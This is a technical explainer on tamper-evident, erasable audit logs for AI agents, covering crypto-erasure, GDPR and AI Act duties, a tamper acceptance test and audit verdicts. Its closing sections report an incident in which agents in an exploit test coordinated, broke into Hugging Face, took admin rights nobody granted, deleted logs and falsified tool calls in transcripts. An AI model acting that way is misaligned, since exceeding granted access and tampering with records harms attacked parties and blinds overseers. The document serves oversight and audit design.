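Passwords are an easier problem than personal data. In aiAuthZ, the gateway that Kodathala built to check agents' tool calls, the agent sends a named placeholder instead of a password or access key, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has allowed the call. If a password gets into a log anyway, the operator should change it first, since somebody may already have read it.

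Customers can't easily replace their names and addresses. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft protocol for people and agents who share a workspace, advises developers to put references and hashes in permanent entries instead of raw content. It says it has not fully solved how to keep logged information confidential. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed instructions, logs a hash of each sensitive argument. The operator can later reveal the original value to someone who needs to check it.

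### A separate key for each payload

The payload is the full content of an entry, such as the test output, which Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt and store outside the chain. To make each payload separately erasable, a recorder could do the following for every entry:

```
s   = 32 random bytes
k   = 32 random bytes
c   = H(s, payload)              → permanent entry, in the chain
box = encrypt(k, s and payload)  → payload store
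k                                → key store
```

An auditor with the key k decrypts the box, hashes the contents and compares the result with c. To erase the payload, the operator deletes k from the key store, which makes the payload and the random value s unreadable. The chain still verifies because the recorder computed it from c, which hasn't changed. The operator should also delete the encrypted box where the storage allows it, in case someone later breaks the encryption.

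The keys take up little room. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute around the clock needs 28,800 keys a day, which fit in less than a megabyte.

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid storing the keys by computing them. They derive a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, then derive a key for each entry from the batch key. An auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand can therefore receive just those three keys. Erasure is harder, because anyone with the batch key can recompute a deleted entry key. The researchers therefore say that the operator must destroy the batch key or re-encrypt it. But the batch key can itself be recomputed from the master secret, so destroying it is not enough while the master secret exists. If the operator destroys both, it loses every other payload that depended on them, unless it has first re-encrypted those payloads under new keys.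 The operator can avoid this problem by using independent random keys.

Separate keys don't help when one payload contains data about several people. If a database query returns fifty customers, destroying the key to erase one customer's row erases all fifty. The recorder could hash and encrypt each row separately, but it would have to identify the rows when it writes the entry. The operator also needs a way to find every payload that mentions a given customer, and an index of customers is another store of personal data to protect.

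### How aiAuthZ removes old content

AiAuthZ implements this kind of removal. Its gateway adds a row to a hash chain for every login result and every decision on a tool call. It stores messages, tool arguments and results in encrypted columns, and the row hashes cover digests (hashes) of that content instead of the encrypted data.

When rows pass the retention period, a redaction pass works through them:

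1. It clears the encrypted columns.
2. It marks the row as redacted but does not delete it.
3. It adds an entry to the chain recording the redaction.

Recomputing the chain afterwards shows no break, because the inputs to the hashes have not changed. Kodathala reports that all 58 of the software's tests pass, including tests of this procedure.

He calls the method crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying a key. But aiAuthZ encrypts all its sensitive columns under one master key, and the redaction pass deletes the encrypted data while the key remains in use. Someone with that key and an old copy of the database could still read the messages. If each payload had its own key, deleting that key would also make the payload unreadable in old copies, unless they included the key.

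The log should record each redaction, because an operator could use privacy as a pretext for removing embarrassing evidence. A redaction made the day after a failed migration is more suspicious than one made at the end of a two-year retention period. The new entry should state which payload the operator erased, when, and under which rule. It should not name the customer who requested the erasure, because that would put her name back in the log. Requiring two people to approve any erasure before the retention period ends, as NIST's catalogue suggests for deleting audit records, would make this abuse harder.

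### What remains of entry 5

How much an auditor can prove after an erasure depends on which fields the recorder put in the permanent part of each entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the exit code in the payload. The table compares their arrangement with one that also makes the exit code and the script's hash permanent in every entry that has them.

| Question after the operator destroys the key | Tool, time and payload hash are permanent | Exit code and script hash are permanent too |
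|---|---|---|
| Did the agent use the shell at that time? | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone changed what remains of the entry? | The chain and checkpoints show it | The chain and checkpoints show it |
| Did the tests pass? | Unknown | No, exit code 1 |
| Did the agent test the version it ran on the live database? | Unknown | No, the hashes differ |
| Which test failed, and on whose record? | Unknown | Unknown |
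| Is a copy of the output that turns up later genuine? | Unknown | Unknown |

The second arrangement is better here because an exit code contains no personal data and is the field that contradicts the false note. The program that checks for a successful test before anyone deletes the backup would also keep working.

The last row follows from destroying the random value s, without which nobody can match a saved copy of the output to c. An operator that expects a dispute therefore has to settle it, or get the customer's agreement, before erasing the payload.

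Some fields can be both evidence and personal data. In Zhao's example of an agent that emails a press address without approval, the recipient's address shows whether the firm's public statement was true, but it may also be personal data. The operator can only restrict who may read it and choose a retention period long enough to cover the likely disputes.

### Guessable values, spare copies and metadata

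A hash does not hide a value that someone can guess. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. The random value s prevents this, because the attacker would also have to guess its 32 bytes. But s has to stay secret, because if the recorder stored it in the permanent entry, the attacker could include it in each attempt.

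Kodathala does not mention a random value in aiAuthZ's digests. If there is none, someone with a redacted table could still confirm that a user had written "yes, delete the backup" by hashing that sentence and comparing the result with the digest. The same weakness would affect any checkpoint that depends on a guessable entry, and nobody can withdraw a checkpoint from a public blockchain.

Spare copies of keys are probably a bigger problem in practice. If the operator backs up its key store every night and keeps each backup for 30 days, a deleted key survives for up to 30 days more. Restoring a backup also brings deleted keys back, so the operator has to use the log's erasure entries to find those keys and delete them again. The operator can put encrypted payloads in write-once storage but must keep the keys somewhere they can be deleted.

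The content may also exist outside the log. Among the places where a deleted fact can survive, Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories, learned skills and embeddings (the lists of numbers that search software computes from text). The customer's record from the failed test went back to the model as tool output, so it may also be in the harness's transcript, the proxy's log and the model provider's records.

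Even after every payload is deleted, the permanent part of the log may identify people. It might show that one employee approved actions at 23:40 on four nights in a row. When aiAuthZ refuses access to a file, it records a reason that includes the file's path. The redaction pass appears to keep that reason, so a path ending in a patient's name would stay in the chain permanently. The recorder can replace each person's name with a random code and store the list of codes elsewhere, so that the operator can later delete the link between the name and the code. But if the code stays the same for years, a colleague may recognise the person from the pattern of their working hours and tasks.

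### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them, when the person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, or when the processing was unlawful.

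The article also has exceptions, which apply only as far as the processing is necessary for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest or under official authority
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

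An operator will mostly be concerned with legal obligations and legal claims. If the customer sues over the migration, the operator may keep the entries it needs to defend itself and should suspend key destruction for them. The exception doesn't cover every payload in the log just because somebody might sue.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate, adopted draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in July 2026. Part of the guidance does not cover a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, which is the closest match to an operator's own hash-chained log, but the Board says that its safeguards could still be useful there. The full guidance matters to an operator who puts any personal data on a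 public chain.

Several of its positions bear directly on the design above:

- An organisation can't excuse non-compliance by saying that deletion is technically impossible.
- The lifetime of the chain is not automatically an acceptable retention period.
- Encrypted personal data are still personal data, and so are hashes of personal data, even salted ones (those computed with a secret random value).
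- After the organisation deletes the secret value, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the value never leaked and the algorithm holds.
- Identifiers in the permanent part need a retention period too.

The EDPB still advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in plain, encrypted or hashed form. If an organisation has to put something there, the Board prefers a proof that the data exist, such as a keyed hash or a cryptographic commitment, with the data stored elsewhere. A commitment binds its maker to a value without revealing it, as c does in the scheme above. The Board accepts that a record may remain after it has lost all its meaning, purely so that people can verify the records around it. Entry 5 fits this description after an erasure, if no permanent field identifies anyone.

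This guidance does not approve any particular method. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) said it had not adopted requests to recognise specific cryptographic approaches as fully compliant. It also rejected the view that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR. The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation, once finished, may clarify whether a leftover hash counts as anonymous. They were still out for consultation in August, according to the law firm Gornitzky's note *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

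The AI Act, by contrast, sets minimum retention periods for the logs of high-risk systems. Article 19(1), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use one. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. The amendment of July 2026 postponed both duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* now gives start dates of December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, the same as for the logging duty in Article 12.

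The two laws seem to defer to each other. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that another law obliges it to keep, while the AI Act's six months apply unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The conflict is smaller for most entries, because the AI Act requires the organisation to keep its logs but doesn't list every payload they must contain. For example, if an agent screens job applications, which would be a high-risk use, the operator might need to keep the application on which the agent based a rejection. It would struggle to justify keeping a stranger's phone number that a faulty tool printed. Separate keys allow it to erase the phone number and keep the rest.

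### Deleting from the notes and from the log

The notes and the log serve different purposes, so an item that is no longer useful in one may still be necessary in the other. A user might tell an agent to forget an old delivery address so that it stops sending parcels there. The agent deletes the address from its notes, but the log entry showing where last week's parcel went is still needed, at least until a dispute over the delivery is unlikely.

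A memory can also remain useful after the log payload it came from has been erased. For example, a company might erase payloads after six months while the agent still needs a year-old note that a customer prefers to communicate in writing. The payload that showed where the note came from would then be gone.

Storing the log and the memories separately makes both kinds of deletion possible. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps its hash-chained audit log in a different database file from the memories. Deleting a memory leaves the hash chain intact, but it also leaves any copy of the memory in the audit entries. The earlier suggestion that the recorder copy every note into the log carries this risk. Entry 8 would still contain a note's text after the agent deleted the note, so that text belongs in an erasable payload too.

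Unlike an instruction to forget, an erasure request under the GDPR requires the operator to search both the log and the agent's memory. The operator may keep data in either one only if the right to erasure doesn't apply to it there. Users may not expect the two to be separate. According to Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT has separate controls for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps, so deleting something from one doesn't delete it from the others.

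If the agent's memory is computed from the log, deleting the address from that memory doesn't last, because the software will put it back the next time it reads the log. Destroying the payload's key removes the address, as long as the software can handle a missing payload and discards its saved summaries. Ding and colleagues describe a method that first withdraws everything derived from a deleted item, then restores only what is still supported without it. This requires knowing what each item was derived from, and a summary written by a model usually doesn't preserve that information.

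### Who may read the log

An agent's action log also records the people who give it tasks. It can show what an employee asked for, how long they took to approve a command, and whether they read the output. A manager could use it to rank staff, even if the company introduced it to investigate failures. The better the log shows who was responsible for an action, the more useful it is for ranking staff. In aiAuthZ, for example, every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest message from a verified user, which ties each action to a named person.

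Encryption can limit what each reader sees. An investigator might get keys to only the eight entries from the migration, and an engineer who wants to know how often tests fail needs only the exit codes. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that their own scheme protects data this way only if the operator cooperates with the audit on those terms. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, every payload in the batch becomes readable.

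*Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes a storage system with an encrypted log for GDPR audits. When a regulator requests the log, the software decrypts the relevant files batch by batch. It also checks the entries' integrity and a running counter, so nobody can pass off an old copy as the current log. Decrypting a whole batch is simpler than managing a key for each entry, but a regulator may see more than the case requires.

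Who can read the log also depends on how the operator divides the work. In aiAuthZ, administrators issue access tokens, set the rules and export the audit records. A small company may need one person to do all of this, but where the jobs can be separated, the person who runs the agents shouldn't also be able to browse everything colleagues wrote to the agents. Exports need particular care because redacting the original database doesn't change a spreadsheet already saved on somebody's laptop. The operator should log who reads which payload and why, and tell employees in advance what it records and what it will not use the records for.

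### Whether immutability and deletion conflict

Ding and colleagues argue that immutability and deletion are "in direct conflict". If a ledger's rules forbid revising entries, the operator can't honour a request to be forgotten without breaking them. They note that links between items can help an operator find and delete whatever depends on a piece of data, but that these links are lost when software condenses old records into summaries.

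Destroying the key answers the objection for payloads. The log's permanent entries can stay unchanged while the customer's data becomes unreadable to everyone, as long as her data was never in the permanent part. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) relies on the same separation, with a hash that stays in the record after the content it points to is gone. The paper makes a claim only about the structure and leaves compliance with the GDPR or similar laws to a separate analysis. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no claim of legal sufficiency either.

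The objection still stands where the recorder put personal data in the permanent part by mistake, as with the patient's name in a file path. A Merkle tree offers a partial way out. The operator can delete entry 5 completely and keep only its hash, t5, and every other entry will still verify. A hash chain can do the same if the recorder hashes each entry before adding it to the chain:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1}, H(entry_i))
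```

A reader who reaches the gap can use the leftover hash to continue past it. But the deletion removes the exit code along with the patient's name, and someone could still guess the deleted text and check the guess against the hash, unless the permanent part also contained a secret random value, which the operator must now delete too. Only the record of the deletion then distinguishes the missing entry from concealment.

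Destroying a key doesn't prove that the data are gone, because a copy of the key may survive in a forgotten backup. An intact chain shows only that nobody has altered the surviving entries, and an erasure entry shows only that the operator recorded a deletion. Ding and colleagues found no work that formally covers deletion across entries, indexes, summaries and later actions with cryptographic proof that nothing remains. The customer therefore has to rely on the operator's word or on an inspection of its backups and systems.

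## Testing the separation and judging claims made from the log

It is easier to check whether a record resists tampering than whether erased data are really gone. A buyer deciding whether to accept a system with a "tamper-proof" record can attack the log on a trial copy. The copy needs the same accounts, permissions and storage settings as the real system. The buyer should also give the agent a job with known steps, such as the eight-action migration, so that any missing entry stands out.

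### An acceptance test in seven steps

The tester works through these steps in order, starting each from a fresh copy of the log:

| Step | Result that passes | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List everything the agent's account and credentials can do | The agent can't change or delete entries, stop the recorder, read a signing key or restore a backup | The record is safe only while the agent chooses to leave it alone |
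| 2. With the agent's credentials, change the exit code in entry 5, then delete the entry | The storage refuses both attempts | The agent can edit its own record |
| 3. As an administrator, remove entries 6 to 8 | The product's own check reports that the log is too short | Someone can hide the latest actions |
| 4. Discard one action's entry before the recorder saves it | A gap in the numbering, or a comparison with another record, exposes the loss | Nobody can claim that the log is complete |
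| 5. Restore a backup made after entry 4 and let the agent continue | The system reports the restoration, and entries 5 to 8 survive elsewhere | Anyone who can restore a backup can erase history |
| 6. Change the exit code, recompute every hash, and compare the log with a checkpoint held outside | The altered log doesn't match the checkpoint, but the original does | The operator can rewrite the log |
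| 7. Reconcile the log with a record that another system wrote | Every item has a match or an explanation agreed in advance | One of the two records is incomplete or false |

The tester should list the agent's permissions as they are set in the running system, not as its documentation describes them, and include every sub-agent and program that the agent can start. This list still covers only what the operator granted. OpenAI reports that before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, agents gained administrator rights over an internal service without anyone having given them those rights. The list should therefore also include any service that the agent and the recorder share.

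The tester should type the edit and deletion commands instead of asking the agent to try them. If the agent refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether it has permission to alter the log, and the next model might not refuse.

A plain hash chain fails the third step because a shortened chain still verifies. If the product relies on checkpoints to detect missing entries, the tester should repeat the step just before a checkpoint is due and note which entries can be removed without detection.

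The result of the fourth step often depends on whether the recorder or the gateway assigns the numbers. If the recorder numbers entries as it saves them, the entry after the lost one takes its number, leaving no gap. If the gateway numbers each action before passing it on, the log will jump from 4 to 6. Neither method catches an action that bypasses the gateway, so the tester should also run one command from a scheduled job and look for it during reconciliation.

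Restoring a backup is harder to detect than deleting entries because it can return the log, the stored hashes and the recorder's own count to the same earlier moment, leaving no conflicts on the machine. Only a copy or checkpoint kept elsewhere can reveal it. The tester should get that checkpoint directly from its holder, since an operator who supplies both the log and the checkpoint can make sure they match.

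A product that fails either of the first two steps is unsuitable wherever the agent might misreport its work. Failing the comparison with an outside checkpoint matters less to a company that keeps the log only for its own use and trusts its administrators.

### False alarms

A checking program that rejected every log would catch all the tampering above, so the tester also has to run it on logs that nobody has altered. If it raises no alarm in a series of clean runs, a common rule of thumb gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

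```
highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs
```

If 20 clean runs produce no alarms, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 clean runs without an alarm. Dai and colleagues' comparison found no false additions in 84 clean runs, which is still compatible with a rate of about 3.6 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an operator with 200 sessions a day would get two false alarms a day, and staff might soon stop reading them.

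The clean runs should include the ordinary events most likely to cause a false alarm, such as a restarted recorder, a corrected clock, a command that the harness sent twice, and a payload that the operator erased under its retention rules. If an alarm goes off, the operator should save both versions of the record before anyone repairs anything.

The operator also needs a rule for alarms that nobody can explain. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents taking a security test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Two weeks afterwards, agents in later runs of the same test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

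That rule is about how agents behave, but it would also suit a log that fails its check. A fast agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 600 in thirty minutes, so any irreversible action should wait from the moment the alarm sounds.

### When the recorder is down

The tester should also shut down the recorder while the agent is working. Blocking only the actions that nobody can undo while it is down is a compromise between halting all work and letting the agent act unrecorded. This can still cause problems, since stopping halfway through the live migration might leave customer records split between two layouts.

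The gateway can queue entries for the permitted actions until the recorder returns. A ten-minute outage at 20 entries a minute produces 200 entries, or about 100 kilobytes at 512 bytes each, so space is rarely a problem. But no checkpoint covers the queued entries yet.

A workable policy depends on what the agent is about to do:

| Action | While the recorder is down |
|---|---|
| Reading the table layout, or running tests on a copy | Continue, with entries in the queue |
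| Editing the script | Continue if the old version is kept |
| Reading customer records or passwords | Wait, because nobody can undo a leak |
| Starting the live migration, deleting the backup or sending an email | Wait until the storage confirms the first entry |
| A live migration that has already started | Finish or reverse it according to a plan made beforehand, then stop |

The gateway or harness has to enforce the policy. The tester can stop the recorder just before action 7, and the system passes if the live script doesn't start. The tester should then repeat the trial, stopping the recorder while the script is running. The system passes this second test if it follows the plan and the log later shows an action with no recorded result.

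Once the recorder is working again, it should add an entry giving the start and end of the outage. The operator may be able to reconstruct the missing actions from the database server's log, but should add them as later entries that name their source. Dating them as though the recorder had written them at the time would falsify the log, even if every detail were correct.

### What a verified log can settle

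Passing every step does not prove that a system's log is tamper-proof. Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about their agents, and considers that no audit can establish the "tamper-proof" part. An auditor can check the log against a checkpoint that another party holds. The auditor can also test the log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write, but this can't reveal missing events that no such record covers.

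To be auditable, in Zhao's terms, a claim must specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to get, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The idea comes from professional assurance work, where, before accepting a job, an auditor checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained.

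An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

A violation is harder to establish when it consists of something that didn't happen. Suppose the operator claims that its agent never runs an untested script on the live database, and the migration log shows version 2 of the script running there but no test of that version. This contradicts the claim only if the log records every test. If the agent could have run tests that the recorder doesn't capture, we can't tell from the log whether the claim is true.

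Zhao applies these verdicts to the invented firm whose agent emailed a press address. The auditable version of the firm's statement about human approval is narrower than the original: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of the firm's policy. That policy lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

Three separate systems write the records. The agent keeps a log of its actions, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The verdict depends on which of these the auditor has and what they contain:

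| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| An email on 4 March for which all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment | This email complied, but the claim still needs every other delivery checked |
| The email of 6 March, with a click in the chat window but no approval on the server | The March claim is contradicted, provided that the server's record is complete |
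| An email from a period for which the firm lost the server's record while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log that verifies but lists three emails, while the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

Losing a log is a failure of record-keeping, but it doesn't prove that anyone sent an email without approval. An auditor who treated the missing log as proof of a violation might accuse someone who had followed the rules.

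The fourth email is the most useful case for a buyer, because the signed log passes every cryptographic check even though it has no entry for that email. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same mail account, in which case the agent's log could be complete. The gateway recorded only the account, so the firm can't tell which of these happened. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email.

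None of the records can show what a person understood when approving an email, or who is legally responsible for it. Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method. Researchers could test it by planting known violations in complete records, removing fields or whole records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. A buyer could add this to the acceptance test by giving the altered records to the staff who would handle a real dispute.

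### Why signatures can't show that a log is complete

Zhao also proves that signatures and checkpoints can't support such a claim by themselves. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out an action but never invents one.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.
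- An approval that an independent writer records under someone's account came from that person.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one. Now take two possible histories of March, in which emails a and b had approval and email c did not:

```
History 1   sent: a, b      log: a, b   checkpoint: H(a, b)
History 2   sent: a, b, c   log: a, b   checkpoint: H(a, b)
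```

The claim that every email had approval is true in the first history and false in the second. If the auditor has only the log, its signatures and its checkpoint, the evidence is identical in both histories, so a rule has to give the same verdict for each. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

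The same argument applies to any log that the audited party submits, if that party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the missing email was never included in the calculation. Giving the checkpoint to an outsider doesn't help either, because the outsider receives a hash of the same two entries.

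The argument fails if every email must pass through a gateway that records it, because the gateway's record would contain c in the second history but not in the first. The proof shows only that such a record is necessary. If some emails can bypass the gateway, the auditor again cannot tell the two histories apart.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is a strong one, because a harness can add statements the model never made. Without it, the log still couldn't support a claim of completeness, because the auditor would have more possible histories to rule out. Claims would also be harder to contradict, because an entry in the agent's own log would no longer prove that the action took place.

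Whether a recorder counts as independent depends on who is checking the log. If an operator trusts its own staff and only wants to check its agent, a recorder that the agent cannot access is independent. The operator's customer is auditing the operator, which controls that recorder, so the customer also needs a second log kept by someone else.

### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

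Investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face had to work with incomplete and partly false records. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

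At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could identify the attack alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, which were enough to reconstruct a timeline but not to establish which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the same account in its own investigation. The link between the two incidents therefore rested on records from both companies.

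*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. It covers only the actions that the company could recover, about 17,600 in total. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved the agent's logs of these actions from an outside server. The agent had administrator rights on that server, so it could presumably have changed the logs. Hugging Face compared the actions with its own platform's logs, which makes the timeline more credible than the agent's logs alone.

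METR's evidence was less independent because OpenAI supplied it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents tried to tamper with their records, mostly because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. Some edited or deleted logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism wrote those. But keeping the transcripts separate did not keep false entries out of them. Roughly 7 percent contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

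The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by sampling messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. In their first set of about 285 transcripts, they could find the writers of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack, and a more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

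OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set. A new sample of 100 messages suggested that the combined set held a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. This was effectively a reconciliation, and it changed the investigation, because METR learned of the falsified tool calls only from the larger set. But it could not reveal agents that had never written on the board, because they left no messages to trace.

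Several other points stayed uncertain:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. METR now thinks that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or no tampering had occurred.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but can't exclude it.
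- METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.
- An earlier message board had existed before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding the affected service cleared that board, although the company's technical report adds that it had preserved the old storage. Virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later.

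OpenAI reports that agents replaced a trusted file in a shared store, and that it found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement. By Zhao's standard, this lack of evidence supports the claim that no other job ran the file only if there is a complete record of such jobs that the agents couldn't alter. Without that record, the claim is undecidable. METR is more explicit about a similar gap. It found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting past entries in its transcript, but it could not rule this out, partly because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after the period it examined.
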